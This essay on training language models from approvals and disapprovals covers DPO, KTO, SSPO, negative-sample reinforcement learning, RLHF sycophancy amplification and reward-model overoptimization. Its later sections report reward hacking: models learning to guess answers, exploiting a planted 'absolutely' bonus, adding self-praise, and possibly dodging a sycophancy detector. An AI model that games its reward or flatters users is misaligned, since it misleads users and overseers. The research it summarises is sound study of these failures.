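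*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful check because it tests DPO and KTO only as baselines for its own method. The researchers trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on small samples of general and medical preferences, and two more on business preferences. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, with a correction for length. KTO had the higher win rate in 9 of these 12 comparisons, with differences ranging from 6.4 points in its favour to 2.3 points against. These results suggest that KTO is a reasonable alternative to DPO, even when the data comes in pairs, but they don't show that either method is better in general.

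KTO is also still in use. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and researchers have used KTO to test whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings leads chatbots to manipulate their users. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies binary labels to a newer goal, fitting a model to individual users.

All the methods in these comparisons learn from a fixed set of answers. Jung and colleagues did not test standard reinforcement learning because research in 2024 had found that online methods, which use fresh answers from the current policy, perform better than these. That research supersedes the original finding by Rafailov and colleagues, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, that DPO was at least as effective as reinforcement learning with a reward model.

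### Guessing the missing labels

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, SSPO, combines a few preference pairs with a large pool of answers that nobody has compared. It needs no reference model by default. An answer's reward is its log probability under the policy, divided by the answer's length and multiplied by β. For the pairs, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) − Δ ),

where Δ is the margin by which the chosen answer should win.

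As the policy learns from the pairs, SSPO looks at how the rewards of chosen and rejected answers are distributed, and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest. It then labels every answer in the pool as approved if its reward is above the threshold and disapproved if it is below. The update makes the first group more likely and the second less likely, as though each had competed against an imaginary answer exactly at the threshold. The full loss is

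g · (loss on the pairs) + (1 − g) · (loss on the guessed labels).

The weight g starts at 1, so the policy learns only from human judgements at first. The weight then falls to the pairs' share of the data, which was about 3% in the main experiment (611 pairs and 20,786 other answers).

Trained with SSPO on those 611 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7%. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. But with 611 pairs and a model from Meta's Llama 3 family, SSPO scored 14.8%, slightly behind the 14.9% of an older method that also guesses labels.

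These gains reflect the extra data as well as the method, since DPO and KTO learned only from the pairs. The pool held answers prepared for fine-tuning, which are mostly good, rather than unrated replies from a deployed chatbot. In one example, the KTO model answered a question about sewing on a button with two vague sentences, while the SSPO model wrote a numbered guide much like one in the pool. The SSPO model may have learned the format of the pool's answers rather than any preference hidden in them.

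A simpler experiment raises a similar doubt. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to prefer the shorter of two words, then swapped the winner and loser in half of the pairs, so the pairs should have taught it nothing. With SSPO, the model still chose correctly 75.7% of the time when trained on ten pairs, but only 56.3% when trained on a hundred. Its success with ten pairs presumably came from the starting model or the pool, not the judgements.

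SSPO also needs an estimate of what share of the answers in the pool are good. For the Mistral model with ten times as many pairs, the win rate was 30.0% when the researchers assumed half were good, and about 26% when they assumed 10% or 90%. Guessed labels inherit the biases of the judgements behind them, such as a preference for crisp answers.

| Method | Data needed | Tolerance of uneven labels | Reference model | Known failure |
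|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of answers to the same question | The question doesn't arise, since every pair has one answer of each kind | Needed | Overfits when each pair has only one judgement; both answers can become less likely |
| KTO | Single answers with either label | Worked with ten disapprovals per approval after reweighting | Needed for best results | Nearly ignores labels that contradict the policy strongly; penalises unpopular topics |
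| BCO | Single answers with either label | The shift adapts to both groups, but unpopular topics need separate reweighting | Needed | Pushes hard on mistaken labels |
| PMPO | Single answers; one kind of label is enough | Can learn from approvals or disapprovals alone | Needed for disapprovals, optional for approvals alone | Collapses on disapprovals if the KL penalty is too weak |
| SSPO | A few hundred pairs or more and a large pool of other answers | Depends on the assumed share of good answers in the pool | Not needed by default | Reinforces its own labelling mistakes |

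## What training on disapproved outputs does

Lowering the probability of a disapproved answer differs from raising that of an approved one in more than direction. A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0, and the push toward an approved answer fades as the answer becomes certain. As a disapproved answer becomes less likely, the logarithm of its probability can fall without limit. Disapproval also doesn't show which answers should replace the bad one, whereas approval identifies an answer that should become more common.

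### One step against an unlikely answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Suppose the chatbot chooses among three whole answers instead of generating tokens. It gives the wrong spoon-for-spoon advice 70% of the time, the correct quantity 20% of the time, and a lecture on the history of baking soda 10% of the time. If a reader disapproves of the lecture, a gradient step of size 1 against its log probability lowers its logit by 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The same step raises the logits of the wrong advice and the correct quantity by their own probabilities, 0.70 and 0.20.

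| | Wrong advice | Correct answer | Lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One step against the lecture | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Three steps against the lecture | 0.96 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| One step toward the lecture | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| One step against the wrong advice | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Training on the complaint about the lecture makes the wrong advice more common and the correct answer rarer, although nobody disapproved of the correct answer. Both logits rise, but the logit of the wrong advice rises more.

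After a small training step against a disapproved answer, another answer gains probability only if its probability exceeds S − p, where p is the probability of the disapproved answer and S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Here S is 0.54 and p is 0.1, so another answer needs a probability above 0.44 to gain. If the reader disapproves of the wrong advice instead, S − p is negative and both other answers gain. S is never larger than the biggest probability, so a small step against the most likely answer always raises the probability of every alternative.

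The push against the lecture's logit grows from 0.90 toward 1 as the lecture disappears. On-policy data, meaning judgements on answers that the current policy produced, limits the effect because readers rarely see the lecture to disapprove of it once it is rare. A fixed dataset has no such limit, since training repeats the same disapproval on every pass.

### Approved answers that become less likely

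In 2024, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described what they called the squeezing effect in language models. Training against an unlikely answer moves probability from most other answers to the one that was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces the effect under DPO to "easy negatives", rejected answers on which the loss is already small. DPO takes smaller steps on pairs containing these answers, but often not small enough to prevent the effect.

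In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a related failure that they call likelihood displacement, in which DPO widens the gap between the approved and rejected answers but makes the approved answer itself less likely. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten such runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

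The model has a vector for each word, and the word's logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves this state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. In a simplified example, the words lie on a line from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. "No" minus "Never" is then +1, which points toward "Yes". A step of size 1 in this direction changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

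Safety training can fail in the same way. Razin and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (2 billion) each write two answers to every unsafe request in a set. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were ranked higher, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of requests, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to increase refusals, but Llama 3's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

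The researchers also derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. Let a be the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each position in the approved answer, and b the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

a · b − ‖a‖²,

which is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for length, prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a loss term that imitates the approved answers also prevented it, but filtering increased refusals more. Displacement may often be harmless in general training, where the probability can move to another good answer.

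On-policy data doesn't fully remove the problem. In GRPO, a common method for training on automatic checks, the policy writes a group of answers to each question. The update weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so below-average answers become less likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update to each of many mathematics questions, restarting from the same model each time. Some correct answers became less likely. When they left out the part of the update that lowers the probability of wrong answers, the probability of many correct answers rose several times more than with the full update.

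The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Penalising every token of such an answer also penalises the sound reasoning it shares with correct ones. But removing the penalty on wrong answers altogether lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues therefore weaken the penalty only on the tokens where it most hinders learning the correct answers. This method outperformed GRPO in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a similar score to identify harmful tokens before each update.

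### Training on one kind of judgement alone

Despite these failures, training on disapprovals alone worked well for Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 7,500 problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them. One version learned only from correct answers and another only from wrong ones.

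The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt. MATH is a set of competition-style problems, and AIME is a harder US competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
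| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Learning from wrong answers alone gave most of the improvement on a single attempt, and the model still solved as many MATH problems in 256 attempts as before. Learning from correct answers alone made the model worse at 256 attempts because its answers had become less varied. The AIME figures are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

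The untrained model could already solve nearly every MATH problem within 256 attempts, so much of the probability taken from wrong answers could go to correct ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that disapproval raises the alternatives in proportion to their existing probability. This is true of the logits, but an alternative's probability can still fall, as the lecture example shows. The problem was less severe in their setting because the wrong answers came from the current policy, which tends to produce answers that already have high probability.

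The result also depends on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared the two kinds of training on three models. A Qwen mathematics model improved with either kind of answer alone, but more with both. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning got worse with either kind alone.

When the third model, a general one, was trained only on correct answers, it learned to guess the final answer without working it out, which Tang and colleagues describe as reward hacking. When it was trained only on wrong answers, its reward fluctuated and it eventually produced garbled characters. Training kept moving probability away from likely tokens, and some of that probability went to irrelevant ones. The probability spread too widely, which is almost the opposite of squeezing.

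Researchers measure this spread with entropy, which is low when a policy nearly always gives the same answer and high when it divides its probability among many. In the baking example, entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.52 after one step against the lecture, but rises to 0.93 after one step against the wrong advice. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in wrong answers, where stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy and stronger penalties on unlikely ones lowered it. Overall, training on correct answers alone lowered entropy and shortened answers, while training on wrong answers alone kept entropy higher and made answers longer. Penalizing an error doesn't reward brevity, so the model can keep exploring longer chains of reasoning.

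With the Qwen mathematics model, Tang and colleagues got the best results on new problems when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues give a reason not to increase the relative weight of wrong answers much beyond that. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. Extra weight on failures produced fast early progress, but later the reward declined and the programs became less varied.

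The explanation from Decugis and colleagues resembles the one for Rocchio's small negative weight. Correct programs have much in common, but wrong ones fail in many different ways, so the updates from wrong programs mostly cancel. The only direction those updates share amounts to suppressing tokens that aren't code. Decugis and colleagues recommend giving failures extra weight only late in training.

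### Questions without a correct answer

All these experiments used automatic correctness checks, which label every answer and ignore its tone. Readers, by contrast, rate few answers and may dislike a correct one. A chatbot trained away from one bad style may also just adopt another, whereas a model trained away from a wrong answer in mathematics has a fair chance of reaching the right one.

*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended medical questions, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use, but its rewards don't come from people either. Each reward combines a format check, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning to that answer, and a score from a language model acting as judge. An answer counts as positive if its reward is at least the average for its group, so a good answer can count as negative if the others are better.

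| Training | CMD questions, judge | CMD questions, similarity | RJUA questions, judge | RJUA questions, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of answer | 0.649 | 0.783 | 0.744 | 0.976 |
| Positive answers only | 0.783 | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.940 |
| Negative answers only | 0.544 | 0.792 | 0.702 | 0.971 |

On the CMD questions, training on positive answers alone gets much better scores from the judge, while training on negative answers alone scores slightly better on similarity to the reference. Combining the two is a reasonable compromise on both sets of questions.

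Zeng and colleagues conclude that negative answers should have about five times the weight of positive ones. Their comparison of weights covers only word overlap and similarity, not the judge's score, and its results are irregular. Similarity on the RJUA questions fell to 0.903 when negative answers had twenty times the weight, but was 0.971 with no positive answers at all. Random variation between training runs may explain part of this, so the exact ratio deserves little confidence.

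Their own method adjusts the ratio during training. It multiplies the weight on positive answers by the current entropy divided by the starting entropy, within fixed limits. Positive answers therefore count for less when the model's answers become too uniform and for more when they become too scattered.

### Disapprovals of old answers

People's judgements of a chatbot's answers often arrive after its developers have updated the policy that produced those answers. An answer that was common when readers disapproved of it may now be rare, like the lecture in the baking example. Research on delayed training suggests giving such disapprovals less weight than they had in the ratios that worked for fresh answers.

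In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that delayed negative answers could dominate the loss and destabilise training on mathematics problems. Multiplying the weight of these answers by a fixed factor below 1 made training more stable. They also propose automatically dividing each answer's update by its average negative log probability per token under the current policy. This multiplies the update by 1.44 if every token in the answer has a probability of 0.5, and by 0.22 if every token has a probability of 0.01.

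Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, reached a similar conclusion by adjusting clipping, a common safeguard that ignores a token's update once the token's probability has moved too far from what it was when the policy wrote the answer. Including more low-probability tokens from wrong answers lowered performance and made entropy fall faster, while including more from correct answers improved performance. Their method adjusts the clipping limits until correct answers contribute a chosen share of the loss.

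The softmax example helps reconcile these results. Disapproval of a common answer spreads probability among the alternatives, so training can weight it more heavily, while disapproval of a rare answer mainly reinforces the answers the policy already favors. Many thumbs-down ratings of an earlier version of a chatbot are probably for answers the current version rarely gives. A developer could check how likely the current policy is to give each disapproved answer before deciding how much the rating should count.

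### Deciding where the probability goes

Reducing the weight of a disapproval slows the squeezing but doesn't determine which answers should gain probability. A KL penalty determines this by holding the policy near the reference model. With the PMPO objective and β = 20, the best policy after a disapproval of the lecture gives the wrong advice 74% of the time, the correct answer 21% and the lecture 5%. The first two keep their original ratio of 7 to 2, so the correct answer gains a little probability instead of losing it.

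The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, because the policy and the reference model are still identical, and it pulls the policy back only after the policy has moved. DPO's reference model doesn't provide the same protection, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The reasoning experiments offer little evidence about the KL penalty, because researchers in that area often make it very small or remove it.

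Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, build the destination into the loss itself. Their starting point is that the policy's answers are a mixture of approved and disapproved ones:

π_old = r · π⁺ + (1 − r) · π⁻

Here π_old is the policy that generated the answers, r is the share of its answers to the question that readers approve, and π⁺ and π⁻ are the distributions of its approved and disapproved answers. If readers disapprove only of the lecture, r is 0.9 and π⁺ assigns 78% probability to the wrong advice, 22% to the correct answer and 0% to the lecture.

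The aim is to train the policy π to match π⁺. Rearranging the equation gives the distribution of disapproved answers that any candidate policy implies:

implied π⁻ = (π_old − r · π) / (1 − r)

Training makes the disapproved answers more likely under this implicit negative policy, which makes them less likely under π. Let R be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under π_old. The loss for a disapproved answer is

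−log[ (1 − r · R) / (1 − r) ],

and it pushes the answer's log probability down with strength rR / (1 − rR). For the lecture, this strength starts at 9, which balances the nine approved answers for every disapproved one. It falls to 0.1 once the lecture is ten times rarer, so the push fades as the answer disappears.

NFT matched or outperformed GRPO on mathematics problems with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The two methods make identical updates when the data is on-policy and each question is suitably weighted. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitating correct answers comes from also using the wrong answers.

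NFT would be harder to apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it needs r for each question. An automatic checker can grade several answers to the same question, but a chatbot's user usually rates one at most. The users who do rate are also unrepresentative, so their approval rate would be a poor estimate of r. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't stop the wrong baking advice from gaining probability, because nobody complained about it.

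### The case for prohibitions

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes the broader claim that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences. Whether one answer is better than another depends on the reader, the context, and interacting qualities such as tone and detail. No finite set of comparisons can capture all of this, so a model learns surface features such as agreement with the user. But errors such as false statements and contradictions are separate faults that someone can check one at a time. Each new prohibition only removes answers, so after enough of them almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

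The position paper has no experiments, and it overstates the evidence it cites. It relies on the results of Zhu and colleagues, which Tang and colleagues could only partly reproduce. It also attributes KTO's success to giving losses more weight than gains, although KTO's recommended settings usually give slightly more weight to gains.

Training on disapproved outputs only shifts probability between answers, whereas a rule can exclude an answer permanently. A gradient step may therefore return some probability to an answer that an earlier step suppressed. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training models to prefer one refusal over another made them comply with unsafe requests they had previously refused.

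Disapproval is also a less reliable sign of error than the argument requires. People disapprove of correct answers they don't want to hear, and someone who asks for something dangerous may press thumbs down on a proper refusal. Cheng cites research showing that people sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a correct one. In those cases they reject the correct answer, so a model that learned only from rejections would repeat their mistake.

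Training on disapprovals alone can create a new bias towards answers that provoke little reaction. Suppose 60% of readers approve of a blunt but correct answer and 20% disapprove, while 10% approve of a vague answer and 5% disapprove. The rest don't react. If approvals count as +1, disapprovals as −1 and no reaction as 0, the blunt answer averages 0.40 and the vague one 0.05. If only disapprovals count, the averages are −0.20 and −0.05, so training favours the vague answer.

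The argument is stronger for explicit, checkable rules, such as a ban on invented citations. But the advantage comes from their being checkable, and a positive requirement such as "gives the correct quantity of baking soda" can be just as easy to check. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may need positive feedback, and would use prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. Even there, prohibitions need something to balance them, because a chatbot that refuses every request never states a falsehood or gives dangerous instructions.

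## How optimisation enlarges small errors in the feedback

Training can go wrong even when every update shifts probability exactly as intended. If raters slightly favour the wrong kind of answer, a policy trained hard on their judgements can end up giving that kind of answer almost every time.

### From a 55% preference to a 96% habit

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to confirm that baking soda and baking powder are interchangeable. The chatbot can agree or correct the mistake. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the reward depends only on this preference, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time.

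Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% preference gives agreement a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. It is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective because, for any policy π, the objective equals

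β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π is the same as π*.

In the example, the factor exp(r/β) multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^(1/β), so optimisation pressure acts as an exponent on the raters' preference. With 1/β = 10, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.19, a probability of 76%.

| Optimisation pressure (1/β) | Agreement if the reference model agrees 30% of the time | Agreement if the reference model agrees 1% of the time |
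|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A chatbot that matched its raters' split would agree 55% of the time. The optimised policy exceeds that rate before 1/β reaches 6. If the reference model rarely agrees, the policy still exceeds 55%, but at a larger 1/β.

The table would stay the same if raters cared about clarity as well as agreement, provided that agreeing answers are as likely to be clear as correcting ones. Clarity would then multiply the average weight of both groups by the same factor, which cancels.

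### Which behaviours grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalise this calculation to any behaviour and any reward. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the policy shows it is

Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. It is positive when answers with the behaviour have higher values of exp(r/β) on average. If p is the starting rate of the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without it, the change equals

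p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the baking example with 1/β = 10, the increase is 0.21 × (7.44 − 1) / 2.93 = 0.46, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always gives the same kind of answer, and say that this effectively eliminates the amplification. The last column of the table suggests that this protection is limited, because at high pressure m₁ grows large enough to outweigh a small p.

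When optimisation pressure is weak, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, so a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, and a behaviour with a lower average reward can become more common. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the 1% that are unusually charming score 3. If 30% of answers agree before training, agreement falls to 16% with 1/β = 1 but rises to 64% with 1/β = 3. A developer who tested only the milder setting would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

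Best-of-N sampling has a similar formula. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. If no two answers tie, the change in the behaviour's rate is

N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) ).

U^(N−1) is the probability that none of the other N − 1 answers scores higher than y. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny bias can have a large effect when nothing else separates the answers. In the baking example, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N draws agrees, which happens 76% of the time with N = 4 and 96% of the time with N = 9. These percentages would be the same if raters preferred agreement by only 51% to 49%. When answers also differ in clarity, a small bias changes the winner less often.

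### How much rater bias is enough

Shapira and colleagues relate the reward to raters' preferences using pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. A positive average therefore means that weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

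Weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the advice is obviously dangerous. Raters then prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because agreeing answers lose so heavily in the dangerous cases. Weak optimisation therefore reduces agreement.

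Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting these choices, and suppose all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The paper then guarantees a positive reward gap only if the average log-odds exceeds

ε / ( δ · (1 − δ) ).

With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22. A 55% preference gives 0.20, which is just below the threshold. The reward gap may well still be positive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

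Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is common, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

### The smallest penalty that prevents growth

A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Too large a penalty would distort the policy more than necessary. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce, while agreeing no more often than the reference model does. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that subtracting the following amount from the reward of agreeing answers produces it:

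λ = max{ 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) }.

In the baking example, a λ of 0.20 exactly cancels the raters' preference at every β, so the chatbot agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy, but it doesn't remove what was already there.

Calculating a separate λ for every question would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all questions that contain a false belief. Both versions require detecting when the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer endorses a belief only through what it emphasises. The policy can also learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by endorsing the belief in phrasing that doesn't trigger the penalty. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman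 in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### Testing the theory on open reward models

The theory assumes a reward model with unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, or followed the chatbot's first answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, a language model generated 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

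On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges and about the same for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. The two sets of instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured preference may be for encouraging language.

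The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N rose, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This supports the theory's main prediction. It also means the same training can make a chatbot more accurate on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

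### How fast a policy finds a planted bias

The exact optimum describes where training is heading, but not how quickly it gets there. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, measured the speed by planting a bias in the reward. They used reinforcement learning against a reward model built from human preferences to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one that wrote out its reasoning before answering and one that answered directly. They added half a standard deviation to the reward of any answer containing the word "absolutely".

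| Training step | Answers with "absolutely", no reasoning | Answers with "absolutely", reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models ended up using the word almost every time, but the reasoning model got there about 30 steps earlier. A higher starting rate can't explain the difference, because the reasoning model used the word less often at first. The experiment covers one word and one base model, so it's weak evidence that reasoning models find such flaws sooner in general.

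The slow start and sudden rise are to be expected, because a policy learns about the bonus only from answers that contain the word. In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of using the word, and the average training step on that parameter is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current rate of use. The steps are about 25 times as large when p is 50% as when it is 1%. A developer who inspected the non-reasoning model at step 40 would have found nothing unusual, but by step 100 the word appeared in 95% of its answers. The KL penalty barely slowed the rise because its coefficient was only 0.001.

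Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that nobody had planted, by comparing answers before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. Answers from both models grew by nearly 170 words. The non-reasoning model added 6.8 bullet points per answer and the reasoning model added 3.1. Closing lines that invited further conversation became more common, by 18 percentage points in the non-reasoning model and 23 in the reasoning model. Self-praise such as "Here is a comprehensive response" also increased, by 11 and 22 points respectively.

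It's harder to call these habits reward hacking, because longer answers may be more useful and people may welcome a follow-up question. When people ranked answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred the reasoning model to the other model 62% of the time. Self-praise is the habit most likely to be reward hacking, since it adds no information.

### Rising scores and falling quality

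Tracking general quality during training, unlike counting a planted word, would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

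The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N sampling
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence, if the formula still holds that far out. It doesn't hold near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

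Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted only to results already seen.

With larger proxy models, the gold score peaked higher and b was smaller, so quality fell more slowly. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved results, but four passes over the same data were no better than one. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

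At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-N sampling to reach a similar score.

Simple random error in the proxy wouldn't make quality fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of quality on average. Noise with a different distribution might lower quality, but Gao and colleagues think quality fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the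 proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

These experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If human judges prefer pleasant but wrong answers, a gold model trained on their choices will score those answers highly, and the fall in true quality won't appear on the curve.

DPO and related methods have no separate reward model, but they show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to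 the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length.

### How far more judgements help

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and gives no information about the quality of the rest. A policy can therefore do no better, on average, than choose the best of the judged answers that suit the question.

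The best of n normal draws is about σ · √(2 · log n) above the mean when n is large. It grows very slowly with n, because exceptional answers are rare. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference model can gain at most σ · √(2K). Together, these facts limit the gain to

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the chance that an answer suits a given question. If every answer suited every question, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 comparisons a gain of at most 5.2σ. Doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion. The formula also suggests how far to let the policy move. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more divergence can't raise the limit, and with an imperfect reward model it may lower quality.

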